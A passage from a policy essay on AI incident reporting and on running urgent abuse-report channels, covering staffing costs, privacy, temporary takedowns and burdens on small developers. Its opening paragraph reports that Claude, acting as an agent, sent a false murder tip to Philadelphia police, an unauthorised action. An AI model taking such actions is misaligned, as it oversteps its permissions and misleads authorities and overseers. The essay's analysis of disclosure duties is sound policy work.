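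The incident laws described above would not clearly have required Anthropic to tell the Philadelphia police anything, because they direct reports to regulators or emergency authorities and the false tip injured no one. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House has since told AI companies to disclose unauthorised actions by their agents. Cross quotes the White House task force as calling this "not optional". It is unclear what would happen to a company that refused.

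A useful reporting duty would require the developer to tell the affected organisation directly, say when its agent acted and what text or commands it sent, and name someone who can answer questions. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is satisfied with its monitoring. That prevents the problem in tests, but customers' agents still have to use the web.

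### What the channel would cost

If ticking a box for danger gets a reply within the hour, some people will tick it for minor errors, such as a wrong birthday. Suppose Tern receives 1,000 reports a day, of which 200 claim danger and ten are real emergencies. At five minutes each, reading the 200 takes about 17 hours, a day's work for two or three people. Tern has enough staff for that, but not for 20,000 machine-written reports from one angry online forum, so it would need to group near-identical reports and slow down senders whose earlier emergencies were false. AI-written wording alone should not count against a sender, since many frightened people will ask a chatbot for help.

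Reporting reduces privacy for both the account holder and the sender. A stranger's report can lead an employee to read someone's conversations, so the reviewer should search for the names and dates in the report, as Tern's did, and not read the rest of the account. Senders submit intimate pictures, addresses and descriptions of abuse, which the company should delete when the case and any appeal are over. Anonymous reporting protects senders who are afraid, but the company can't ask them questions unless the form gives them a private way to return to the case.

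Short deadlines also encourage staff to remove material before they have considered the notice carefully. The best protection is to make early measures temporary, so that an urgent suspension or filter ends after, say, 14 days unless a reviewer confirms it with reasons. The company should also publish how often these measures are appealed and reversed, because a very low reversal rate might mean either that reviewers are accurate or that nobody can get through to appeal. Temporary measures don't suit nude images, where restoring a picture by default could do more harm than leaving a lawful one offline.

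The most serious drawback is the burden on small developers. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least five full-time employees, which a company of ten cannot spare. Small developers could pay for a shared night service, or the company that supplies their underlying model could include one in its price. Regulators could also set the fastest deadlines according to what a product does and how many people use it, because a recipe chatbot with 5,000 users will rarely receive an emergency report. A two-person start-up can meet the slower deadlines by publishing an address, reading the messages every other day and replying with a reason.
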